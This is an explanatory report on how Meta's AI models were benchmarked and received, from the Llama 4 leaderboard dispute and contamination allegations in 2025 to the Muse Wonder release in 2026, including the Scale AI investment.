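# Meta's return to the AI frontier: from Llama 4 to Muse Wonder, 2025–2026

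## What "the frontier" means and how models are compared

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released two AI models on 12 October 2026: Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full. Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which built them, called them "true frontier models, competitive with the best models in the world" (Fried, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the *Financial Times* that the company had reached the "frontier" (Forlini, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, 2026). This was news because Meta had been trying to catch up with its rivals since its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, disappointed developers and set off a dispute over a leaderboard ranking. In a September 2026 interview, Zuckerberg described the time after Llama 4 as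 the scariest moment (龙, *扎克伯格谈Muse*).

A frontier model is, roughly, one about as capable as the best then available. There is no set threshold, and people use the word loosely. When Meta released an earlier model, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September 2026, Wang called it "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026), which leaves open whether it was one. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis was less careful, headlining its article that day "Muse Spark 1.3: Meta reaches the frontier" (linked from a later announcement, Artificial Analysis, 2026). The model was then third in the firm's ranking, behind two Anthropic models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

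"Frontier" has two other meanings in the same coverage, both easy to confuse with a claim about rank. Nusca (2026), in *What Muse Wonder and frontier AI means for Meta*, treats it as a product class, the bigger, smarter and slower end of a company's range. Testers also use the technical term "Pareto frontier" when comparing capability against cost. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both cheaper and at least as good. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Muse Ember, a small, cheap model, on the Pareto frontier, although the model scores far below the leaders.

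### Three readings of the claim

In its strongest sense, "at the frontier" means that no available model is more capable overall. To support that claim, Meta would need first place on a broad measure run by someone else, and preferably on more than one, since each measure combines different tests. Which model ranks first can also depend a good deal on how much each test counts. On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest total but came first on only three tests. Five other models, including Muse Wonder Full, led the remaining six.

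A weaker reading is that the model comes within a small margin of the leader. Showing this requires measuring the gap on the same version of the same test, with both models at stated settings. No accepted standard defines a small gap, so people can disagree about whether a gap is small. One sensible approach is to treat the models as tied for practical purposes if a rerun could easily reverse their order. Another is to count how many months earlier the leading company already had a model that good.

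The remaining possibility is that a model leads on some kinds of task. Meta's announcement, *Muse Wonder* (2026), claims "state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional agentic tasks". State of the art means the best result so far, and agentic tasks are those a model works through in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a terminal. First place on several tests of that kind would support the claim, provided outsiders wrote and ran at least some of them. A single first place is weak evidence, because the nine tests have six different leaders and a narrower category is easier to win.

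Wang's statement to Axios combines the second and third readings. "Competitive with" is a claim about margin, and Wang added that the models were particularly strong at agentic work. These claims are much weaker than saying Meta has the best model in the world, and they need different evidence.

### How developers build a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data. At each point the model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct continuation slightly more probable. The resulting base model contains a lot of information about language, code and the world, but it mostly just continues whatever text it receives.

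Post-training trains the base model to perform tasks and behave in certain ways. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, many times. A grader scores each attempt, perhaps by running the repaired program, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A model improves most at the tasks it practises, which the developer chooses.

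For most current models, a score depends on both training and the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much computation the model spends on a problem before it answers. At high effort, a model may write pages of intermediate working, try an approach, check it and start again. On version 5 of the index, Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 points on low effort and 58 on "max", the highest setting, which cost about ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference within one model is much larger than the 8-point gap between the first and sixth models on the same list.

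So readers can learn little from a score without an effort setting. Comparing all models at max is reasonable, but it rewards willingness to spend, and few customers will pay for that setting on everyday work. Testers don't always do this, either. On that list, the leaders appear at "max", while the sixth model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, appears at "high".

### Developers' own tables

Developers usually publish a table of benchmark scores with a new model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. These tables are useful because they come out on release day and cover tests that few others have run, but the developer controls nearly everything about them.

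The result of a comparison depends partly on which tests and models are in the table. PyTorchKR's *Meta, Muse Wonder 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, describes Meta's October table, which has 14 rows and five models of Meta's choosing. One of the two Muse models comes first in seven rows. But Muse Wonder Full, which earned most of those first places, is available only to subscribers of Muse Code, Meta's coding agent. The ordinary Muse Wonder, which outside developers can use through Meta's programming interface, beats all three rival models in four rows. Meta therefore leads in half the rows if Muse Wonder Full is counted, and in four of the 14 if it is not. MemoryBench, one of the rows where Meta reports a large lead, is also Meta's own internal test. It may still be a good test, but rivals had no chance to prepare for it and outsiders cannot easily check it.

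Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes benchmark questions. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers gather training data from the web, where benchmark questions often appear with their answers. The model may then reproduce answers it could never have worked out, so its score overstates its ability on new problems. The usual remedy is to keep the questions or the answers private. This helps a lot but doesn't eliminate the risk, because testers have to send the questions to the developer's servers if the model runs only there.

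Keeping a benchmark's questions private does not stop developers from tuning for the test. A developer who knows that a popular benchmark consists of bug fixes in open-source projects can post-train on thousands of similar bug fixes without ever seeing the real ones. The model's score rises because it has become better at that sort of bug fix, but it may be no better at anything else. The slang for this is "benchmaxxing", and Meta addresses the complaint in its announcement. The company compared Muse Spark 1.3 with Muse Wonder Full at several effort settings, plotting scores on tasks it had targeted in post-training against scores on tasks it had not. Both models improved on the untargeted tasks as effort rose. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted ones than the older model's trend would predict, which Meta attributes to the larger, stronger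 base model.

This is the right experiment to run, and the explanation is plausible. But it compares two Meta models on tasks that Meta sorted into the two groups. A model that generalises better than its predecessor can still generalise worse than a competitor's model.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its task and tools during a test, returns the results of its actions and sets limits. If a harness stops every attempt after 50 steps, a model that would have finished on the 60th gets a zero. Artificial Analysis runs several tests in its own harness, Stirrup, so that every model works under the same conditions. Testing each model in its own developer's software is closer to what customers buy, but makes it harder to separate the quality of the model from the quality of the software.

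The two approaches can give different results. When Artificial Analysis tested the small model Muse Ember inside Muse Code, it scored 46, compared with 37 for Anthropic's comparable Claude Haiku 5.5 inside Anthropic's own coding agent. On the two coding tests in the Intelligence Index, each model won one. The tasks differed as well as the harness, so this is only weak evidence that the harness affected the result.

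Small differences in set-up matter when the leading models have similar scores. PyTorchKR notes that on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, Muse Wonder Full scores 57.5% in Meta's table but 53.1% on the test's official leaderboard. That 4.4-point difference is larger than the model's 1.8-point lead over second place on the official leaderboard.

### Leaderboards that run on votes

LMArena, a public leaderboard, works without fixed questions. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before learning which models wrote them. The site then turns a large number of such votes into a rating for each model, by a method close to the Elo system in chess. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, the predicted chance that A wins a vote is

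P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A and B are compared 100 times and A wins 64 of the votes, the formula gives a rating gap of 400 × log10(64/36), or almost exactly 100 points. If B also beats a third model, C, in 64 votes out of 100, then C is 100 points below B and 200 below A. The formula then predicts that A would beat C about 76% of the time, even if the two have never been compared. When real votes between A and C differ from that prediction, the calculation finds the ratings that best fit all the votes.

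A hundred votes is far too few to measure the gap between A and B precisely. Because of chance, the true gap could be anywhere from about 30 to 175 points. With 10,000 votes and the same 64% share, the range shrinks to roughly 93 to 107.

The arithmetic is sound, and because visitors write their own questions, there is no answer key to leak. But the votes measure preference, and few visitors can check a hard proof or run a long program, so a fluent, friendly, well-formatted answer can beat a correct one. A developer can tune a model to produce such answers. It can also submit a version that differs from the one it releases, which was the main issue in the Llama 4 dispute. Votes on single answers are also weak evidence of whether an agent can finish a job that takes hours.

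### Composite indexes

A composite index averages the results of many tests, giving some more weight than others. Here is an invented example with four categories.

| Category | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 60 | 48 |
| Coding | 50 | 44 |
| Science | 40 | 56 |
| General | 50 | 48 |

With a weight of 25% for each category, P scores 0.25 × (60 + 50 + 40 + 50) = 50 and Q scores 49, so P leads by one point. If the weight for science rises to 40% and the others fall to 20% each, P scores 0.2 × (60 + 50 + 50) + 0.4 × 40 = 48 and Q scores 0.2 × (48 + 44 + 48) + 0.4 × 56 = 50.4. Q now leads, although neither model has changed. A one-point lead on a composite is therefore a weak basis for calling a model the best in the world, even before accounting for measurement error.

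The Intelligence Index has four categories weighted at 25% each, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and individual tests count for 5% to 15% of the total. A ten-point lead on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test weighted at 15%, adds 1.5 points to the total. The same lead on GDP.pdf, where models answer questions about long documents, adds 0.5 points. GDP.pdf is the test that Muse Wonder Full led in October.

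Tests in which the model uses tools make up 70% of the index's weight, so the mix is fairly favourable on paper for Meta's claim about personal agents. But those tests cover office, coding and science tasks. None of the nine tests measures how well a model remembers a user from one conversation to the next, which Meta emphasises, so the index score is weak evidence either way for that claim.

A composite score from an outside firm avoids the worst problems with developers' tables because the firm chooses the same tests, harness and settings for every model. Contamination and tuning can still distort the scores. Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private, held-out tests to 40% in version 4.2 of its composite, expressly to make gaming harder, and raised it to 60% in version 5.

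Because of those revisions, scores from different versions are not comparable. Testers have to replace tests as models improve, because they can't use a test to distinguish the leading models once all of them get nearly everything right. For version 5, for example, Artificial Analysis took the 70 research-level physics problems in CritPt and dropped the 30 that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. A model that solves those 30 and half of the other 40 would score 71% on the full set but 50% on the remaining 40.

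The index moved from version 4.2 to 4.3 in three days in September 2026, and to version 5 on 27 October. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 just before these changes. Muse Wonder Full is a stronger model but scored 56 in Meta's October table, so comparing the two scores directly would wrongly suggest that Meta's models had become worse.

The gaps between models also change between versions, which matters more when judging a claim to be close behind the leader. The best open-weights model (one whose trained parameters the developer publishes, or in this case had promised to publish) was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3, but the gap was 12 points on version 5. Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index, which uses one continuous scale to allow comparisons over time.

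## Llama 4 and the leaderboard dispute, April to June 2025

Meta won its standing among developers by letting them download its models. The first LLaMA (Large Language Model Meta AI) came out in February 2023, and Meta has offered the models under a permissive licence since Llama 2 in July of that year, according to TechTarget. Companies could run a Llama model on their own machines and train it further on their own data. Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI and others built new models on top of Llama. In *Mark Zuckerberg*, a spring 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel, Zuckerberg said that Llama had been the only really innovative open-source model a year earlier, but that there were now several good ones. Llama 4 therefore arrived in a much more crowded field than Llama 3 had.

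### Scout, Maverick and Behemoth

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and released two models, Scout and Maverick, for download that day. It also previewed a third, Behemoth, which it was still training. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives the models' sizes.

| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Routed experts | Advertised context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | 10 million tokens |
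| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | 1 million tokens |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | nearly 2 trillion | 16 | none given |

The two parameter counts differ because these were Meta's first mixture-of-experts models. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. An ordinary, "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel blocks called experts, and a small router selects which ones handle each token. Maverick alternates dense layers with mixture-of-experts layers. In each mixture-of-experts layer, every token goes to a shared expert and to one of 128 others.

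Maverick therefore uses only about 4% of its parameters on any one token. Computation per token depends mainly on the active parameters, so Maverick needs roughly a twenty-fourth as much as Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. That makes it fast and cheap to run, but it doesn't save memory, because the next token may use any of the experts. At four bits per parameter, Scout takes up about 55 gigabytes and fits on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Maverick takes up about 200 gigabytes and needs a server with several such chips.

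Some of the developers who liked Llama had no such hardware. Zuckerberg told Patel that the most popular Llama 3 model was the 8-billion-parameter version, which takes up about 4 gigabytes at four bits per parameter and can run on a laptop. Llama 4 launched without a comparable model, but Zuckerberg said one code-named "Little Llama" would probably follow within a few months.

Meta used Behemoth mainly to train the smaller models through distillation, in which a small model learns to match the probabilities that a large model assigns to every possible next token. This gives the small model more to learn from than the one token that actually came next. Meta credited the quality of Scout and Maverick partly to Behemoth. It also reported that Behemoth beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all answering without long intermediate reasoning, on several science and mathematics tests.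 The newsletter article *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* noted that Behemoth trailed the reasoning models OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zuckerberg called the released models, Scout and Maverick, "mid-size to small" and described Behemoth as "our first model that's sort of at the frontier".

Meta announced a context length of ten million tokens for Scout. Context length is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and ten million tokens is dozens of long novels. But Meta had trained Scout on sequences of at most 256,000 tokens, about a fortieth of that, and relied on the model's design to handle the rest. Models usually attach position information to each token and can fail on positions beyond those used in training. In Scout, some of the layers that look back at earlier text use no position information, which is meant to help with longer inputs.

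Meta supported the claim by testing whether Scout could find a short passage hidden in a long text and how well it predicted the next token across 10 million tokens of code. A model can do both without being able to follow an argument or a plot through a long document.

### The "experimental" Maverick

Meta also announced that Maverick had a rating of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on visitors' votes. That put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" of the model, which appeared on LMArena as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. Meta never offered this version for download.

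Within two days, testers reported that the Maverick they had downloaded behaved differently from the one on the leaderboard. According to AI News, Meta told reporters that it had submitted a version "optimized for conversationality". LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, including the visitors' questions, both answers and the votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers as consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons.

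LMArena's "style control" setting estimates how much length and formatting sway voters and removes that effect from each model's rating. With it switched on, the experimental Maverick dropped from second place to fifth. Presentation therefore explains some of its success, though fifth was still a good result.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes at length, LMArena put most of the blame on Meta. It said Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that this was a custom model tuned for human preference. It also promised to update its policies. As Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, LMArena had not banned such models. Meta had also labelled this one "experimental", but it did not tell readers that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

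LMArena then tested the downloadable version. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, below much older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When Patel interviewed Zuckerberg later that spring, it was 35th.

The fall from 2nd to 32nd isn't good evidence that the released Maverick was the world's 32nd-best model. The Decoder noted that the ratings in that part of the list were very close together. Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 also ranked above Claude Sonnet 3.7, which many developers preferred for real work. Zuckerberg used the same example with Patel to argue that the leaderboard was a poor guide. He then said that it was "relatively easy for our team to tune a version" of Maverick that would come near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. This confirms the main complaint, because a company that can gain 30 places by tuning for the leaderboard can't fairly use the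 tuned model's score to advertise another model.

### Choosing the best of 27

At the end of April, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one submission. They studied about two million votes covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing how rarely visitors saw Cohere's model.

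LMArena let developers test unreleased models on the live site under invented names. To identify the developers, the researchers ran a script that entered about 150 comparisons a day from January to March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. LMArena discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so this did not affect the ratings. Twenty-seven models named Meta, including "kronus", "polus" and seven versions of "unicorn-engine", while 10 named Google and 7 named Amazon. The researchers found another 16 Meta models on LMArena's image leaderboard, bringing Meta's total to 43.

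Asking a model who made it is an unreliable way to identify its developer. In the same data, some of LMArena's own experimental systems said they were ChatGPT, because they passed questions on to other companies' models. A model that another company had built on Llama might also name Meta. Some of the 27 identifications rest on a single answer, while "kronus" named Meta 73 times. The count could therefore be off by a few, but LMArena did not dispute it, though it disputed many other things in the paper.

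Testing many versions can inflate a score even if none of them is any better than the others. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each collects 3,000 votes. Their true ratings are the same, but the measured ratings vary by chance. For evenly matched opponents, Singh and colleagues give the standard deviation of a rating after n votes as

σ_noise = 347.4 / √n,

or about 6.3 points for n = 3,000. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. If the company publishes only the best result, it can expect a rating about 13 points too high.

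Real variants also differ in quality. One of the paper's examples assumes that their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Combining this with the noise gives

σ_total = √(20² + 6.3²) ≈ 21,

so the best of the 27 will on average score about 42 points above the typical variant. Only about 4 of those points are luck. The other 38 are real, in the sense that the chosen variant would go on winning more votes than its siblings. The authors use a simpler approximation, √(2 ln N), instead of the exact multiplier. For 27 variants this gives 2.57 instead of 2.0, which exaggerates the effect by more than a quarter.

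The paper's estimates of the effect are inconsistent. Its summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but the main text and appendix give about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures come from simulations, and they depend almost entirely on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. No one has published the ratings of Meta's private models, so outsiders can't work out how much Meta gained.

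The researchers also tried it on the real leaderboard with Cohere's models. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap is well within chance, as the test was meant to show. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. That 38-point gap is probably not all chance, but it comes from a single pair.

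LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the simulated gains had nothing to do with its actual data. LMArena estimated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that the effect disappears as new votes come in after release. This is close to the 14 points calculated above for 50 identical copies, so the two sides roughly agree on how much luck adds to a score, but they disagree about whether the rest of the gain is a distortion. LMArena argued that any large gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good.

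That argument works if the company releases the model it picked. Users then get the 38 real points in the example, or at least an assistant whose answers people like more. Meta released a different Maverick, so people who downloaded it didn't get that improvement. LMArena told critics that it published scores only for models that developers release publicly, but the score it published for the experimental Maverick earlier that month had broken this rule.

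Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address cherry-picking. He argued that the leaderboard rewards gaming if companies can test dozens of models and keep the losing scores secret. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish the score of every variant and to cap how many a company can test at once, perhaps at three. LMArena went less far, saying that any developer could already test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that it would state this more clearly. It also promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel.

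Private testing also gives a company more data, because each variant collects visitors' questions. When Cohere went from one model on the site to three, its share of the questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. To measure how much such questions help, the researchers trained a small model on different mixtures of data. With no leaderboard data, it won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions that resembles LMArena's. With 70% leaderboard data, it won 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, hardly changed (66.5% and 65.9%), so the training seems to have taught it to give answers that score well with ArenaHard's judge and little else. LMArena replied that this judge is an AI model, so the result may not carry over to human voters. The paper contains no evidence that Meta trained on the questions it collected.

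### The accusation about test sets

The day after the release, an anonymous writer who claimed to have worked on Llama 4 made a different accusation. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* prints a translation in which the writer says that the model still lagged far behind the best open models after repeated training, and that Meta's leaders then suggested mixing test sets from various benchmarks into post-training to make the results look acceptable. The writer claimed to have resigned over this and to have asked Meta to leave their name off the technical report.

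Training on test questions would have been much worse than submitting a special version to a leaderboard. The experimental Maverick did win those votes, and the deception was letting people think it was the released model. Deliberate contamination would have made the scores of the model Meta did release unreliable. The accusation has no bearing on the LMArena result, since visitors there write their own questions.

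Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, publicly denied the accusation, writing, "That's simply not true and we would never do that." ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reported the denial, as did other outlets. Al-Dahle had an obvious interest in denying it, but the accusation remains unproven. The accuser was anonymous and offered no documents, training logs or test results, and the post describes a suggestion by management without showing that anyone carried it out.

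In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who was leaving to found a start-up, told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Some readers thought this settled the matter. He said the team had "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His account supports the complaint about special versions and extends it beyond LMArena, since he referred to more than one benchmark. Fortune (2026) similarly wrote that Meta later admitted using unreleased versions, fine-tuned for specific tasks, to raise its scores on those tasks.

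LeCun did not say that Meta had trained any model on the test questions, and using a different model for each benchmark does not require doing so. His account should be treated with some caution because he was on poor terms with the new management. But what he said about special versions fits what Zuckerberg had told Patel months earlier, so that part is probably right.

### Results from outside Meta

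Anyone could download and test the released models, so independent results arrived within days. Artificial Analysis first gave Maverick 49 points and Scout 36 on its Intelligence Index, which then used seven tests and an older scale. GPT-4o had 50, and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek's V3 had 53. Meta had claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o across a broad range of benchmarks and matched DeepSeek V3 on reasoning and coding, but it fell slightly short of both claims.

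Part of the initial shortfall came from the scoring. Artificial Analysis had been marking multiple-choice answers wrong if the model wrote "The best answer is A" instead of using the expected format. After it began to accept this wording, Maverick rose from 49 to 50 and Scout from 36 to 43, a gain larger than the gap between Maverick and DeepSeek V3.

Maverick also looked good for its price, scoring close to GPT-4o at up to a tenth of the cost. It used 17 billion active parameters, compared with 37 billion for DeepSeek V3. These results are not evidence against the accusation about test sets, because Artificial Analysis used public benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond, on which a model that had memorised the answers would also have done well.

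Llama 4 did worst on long texts. Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether a model can follow a complicated plot, including what each character knows and when. At 120,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% of the questions correctly, Maverick 28.1% and Scout 15.6%. Maverick did no better than the older Llama 3.3. This is a single test by a small organisation, but the gap is large. The length is also less than half of the 256,000 tokens on which Meta had trained Scout, so the problems began well below the untested lengths in the millions of tokens. Meta was still advertising a 10-million-token context for Scout on its developer page, *Llama 4*, in August 2026.

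By the time of the Patel interview, small reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini were also beating Maverick on several major benchmarks. Zuckerberg answered that Meta cared more about speed and cost, because people using a consumer app don't want to wait half a minute for a reply. He said Meta was working on a Llama 4 reasoning model but gave no date. Putting speed and cost first was reasonable for an assistant inside WhatsApp, but it was less helpful to developers who wanted to use the model to write software or solve hard problems. By 2025, the leading companies were competing on those tasks.

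### The delay of Behemoth

Behemoth was supposed to resolve doubts about Meta's best work. On 15 May 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from unnamed sources, that Meta had postponed it again. Meta had planned internally to release it in April, at its first conference for AI developers, and had then moved the release to June. According to Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away*, it would now come in the autumn or later. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, pointed out that Meta had never publicly committed to a date. In January 2026, the technical notes *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) still listed Behemoth as a preview and only Scout and Maverick as releases.

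The *Journal*'s sources said that engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly. Training problems had held it back, and some people inside Meta doubted that it was enough of an advance to release, as Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ* summarises. SiliconANGLE's *Meta to postpone release of Llama 4 Behemoth model, report claims* (2025) adds that Meta reportedly worried Behemoth would not live up to the company's earlier claims. Meta had already published benchmark scores for the model while it was still in training.

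Meta had hinted at some of the difficulty in its announcement. To post-train a two-trillion-parameter model, the team had to "completely overhaul and revamp the recipe", discard 95% of its worked examples as too easy or too poor to be useful, and rebuild the software for reinforcement learning. Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta was also still working out how ordinary developers could use a model that large.

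There are several explanations for why Llama 4 as a whole disappointed people. Al-Dahle blamed the companies and volunteers who were running the models. He wrote that Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and that it would take several days to get every installation working properly. This may well explain some of the complaints from the first weekend, but not why Maverick was still 32nd on LMArena a week after the release, or why Meta kept delaying another model, which no one outside the company was running.

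Press reports instead point to weak models. The day before the launch, *The Information* reported, citing people close to the matter, that Meta had repeatedly delayed Llama 4 because it was doing worse than expected on technical benchmarks, according to MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025). The *Journal* reported much the same about Behemoth six weeks later. Both reports relied on anonymous sources, but *The Information*'s sources spoke before the launch, so they could not have been reacting to the bad reception. Neither report explains what went wrong in training.

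Another reason, Zuckerberg said, was that optimising too much for public benchmarks had "led us astray" and had not produced the assistant that Meta's users liked best. In public he was still "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 releases. LeCun later said that inside the company Zuckerberg was "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’* (Small, 2026) quotes LeCun as saying that Zuckerberg then sidelined the entire generative AI organisation. By June 2025, Zuckerberg was building a new one under an outsider.

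## The Scale AI investment and the hiring drive, June to August 2025

The outsider was Alexandr Wang, who had started Scale AI in 2016 as a first-year student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. AI developers paid Scale to have people prepare their training data. In its simplest form, data labelling means marking up raw material for a model to learn from, such as by outlining every pedestrian in a street photograph. For chatbots, workers write good answers to sample questions or choose the better of two answers, and developers use the results in post-training. Forbes' *Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) describes large numbers of clickworkers, alongside lawyers, engineers and people with doctorates, who produced data for models such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

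Scale also tested models. In April 2025 it released Scale Evaluation, a platform that runs language models against benchmarks to find weak points and flags where more training data would help, according to the encyclopedia entry *Scale AI*. Testing could lead to data sales, since a customer who learned that its model was bad at tax law could then order training data on the subject. Testing models and supplying data also gave Scale an unusually good view of what competing laboratories were working on.

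### The terms of the deal

On 12 June 2025, Scale announced that Meta was investing $14.35 billion, according to Scale's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025). Most reports give $14.3 billion. Meta paid in cash for a 49% stake without voting rights, as Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported. The implied value of the whole company is

$14.35 billion / 0.49 ≈ $29.3 billion,

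which matches the "over $29 billion" in the law firm's announcement.

A year earlier, investors had valued Scale at $13.8 billion. At that valuation, a 49% stake would have cost about $6.8 billion, roughly $7.6 billion less than Meta paid. Some of the difference may reflect Scale's growth since 2024. But Meta was also getting Wang and a larger supply of data, which an ordinary investor would not, so the $29 billion valuation is a poor guide to what anyone else would have paid.

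Meta could easily afford the deal, which cost about ten weeks' earnings. Its *Form 10-Q* (2025) reports a profit of $18.3 billion for the quarter. Meta recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an equity investment and did not explain the remaining roughly $0.5 billion in its note on the investment.

In the same note, Meta wrote that it had no significant influence over Scale's operations. That is a fair description of its shareholding, but Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, so one of Meta's most senior executives still had a say in running a company that worked for Meta's competitors.

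Much of the money went to Scale's existing owners. Scale planned to distribute some of it to shareholders and to staff with vested equity (shares or options they had already earned), according to the newsletter article *Meta Befriends Scale AI*. Scale's investors included the venture capital firm Accel and the investment firm Coatue (Fortune, 2025). Wang, who had become a billionaire through Scale by age 24, was presumably among the largest beneficiaries.

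### Why Meta did it

The usual explanation for the deal is that Meta wanted Wang. Fortune called it the world's most expensive "acqui-hire", a purchase of a company made mainly to hire its people. Scale's finance chief, Dennis Cinelli, rejected that description in CNBC's *Scale AI’s life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025), pointing out that Scale was still independent and signing large contracts. Scale did carry on as a business, but Meta could still have made the deal mainly to hire Wang. Meta got no votes, the companies did not combine any products, and only about ten of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees went with him, so it is hard to see what else could have justified the price.

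In its official statement, Meta first promised to "deepen the work we do together producing data for AI models". It was sensible to want better data after Llama 4, but that does not explain why Meta needed to own almost half of Scale, since it was already a customer and could have ordered more. Scale also said it would keep serving other developers, so Meta was not buying exclusive access.

Speed better explains why Meta didn't buy all of Scale. The deal was first reported on 10 June, and Meta completed it before the end of the month. Buying the whole company would probably have meant a long wait for regulators. Other large companies had already found ways to avoid that wait. Microsoft hired the chief executive of the chatbot company Inflection AI, along with colleagues and technology, and Google made a similar arrangement with Character.AI. A month after the Scale deal, Google spent about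 $2.4 billion to hire the chief executive of the coding start-up Windsurf and other senior staff, without taking a stake in the company.

Meta had more reason than most companies to avoid a takeover of Scale AI, since it was already fighting competition authorities in the United States and Europe. Commentary at the time, including ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment*, gave this as the reason Meta took only a minority stake. Meta never said so itself, and Axios noted that regulators could object even to a minority stake.

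The plan's obvious weakness was that Wang had built a company that supplied the leading laboratories but had not led the training of a frontier model. Zuckerberg praised him to staff as "the most impressive founder of his generation", but introduced the researchers he had hired by the models they had helped to build. LeCun, who was hardly neutral, later called Wang young and inexperienced in the interview in which he criticised the Llama 4 results.

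According to Zuckerberg, Scale had worked on almost all the leading models, so Wang probably knew a lot about which data and tests other laboratories found useful. That knowledge is little help when a training run on thousands of chips goes wrong, or when a team has to choose between two designs for a new model. The head of a large laboratory can leave those decisions to capable colleagues, so the success of Wang's appointment also depended on whom Meta could recruit.

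### What happened to Scale

Scale's largest customers had reason to leave as soon as the deal became public. A developer that orders training data reveals which skills it is trying to improve, and may also hand over the output of unreleased models. Garrett Lord, chief executive of the rival data company Handshake, said in *Meta’s $14B Bet on Scale AI Backfires, Triggers AI Trust Crisis* that laboratories don't want competitors to work out what data they use. Lord stood to gain from customers leaving Scale, but his argument is a good one.

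Google and Elon Musk's xAI reportedly paused their work with Scale. Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, according to Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, which compiles other reports. That would equal almost a quarter of Scale's 2024 revenue of $870 million. OpenAI also left, but said it had already been winding down its work with Scale, so the deal may not have caused that loss.

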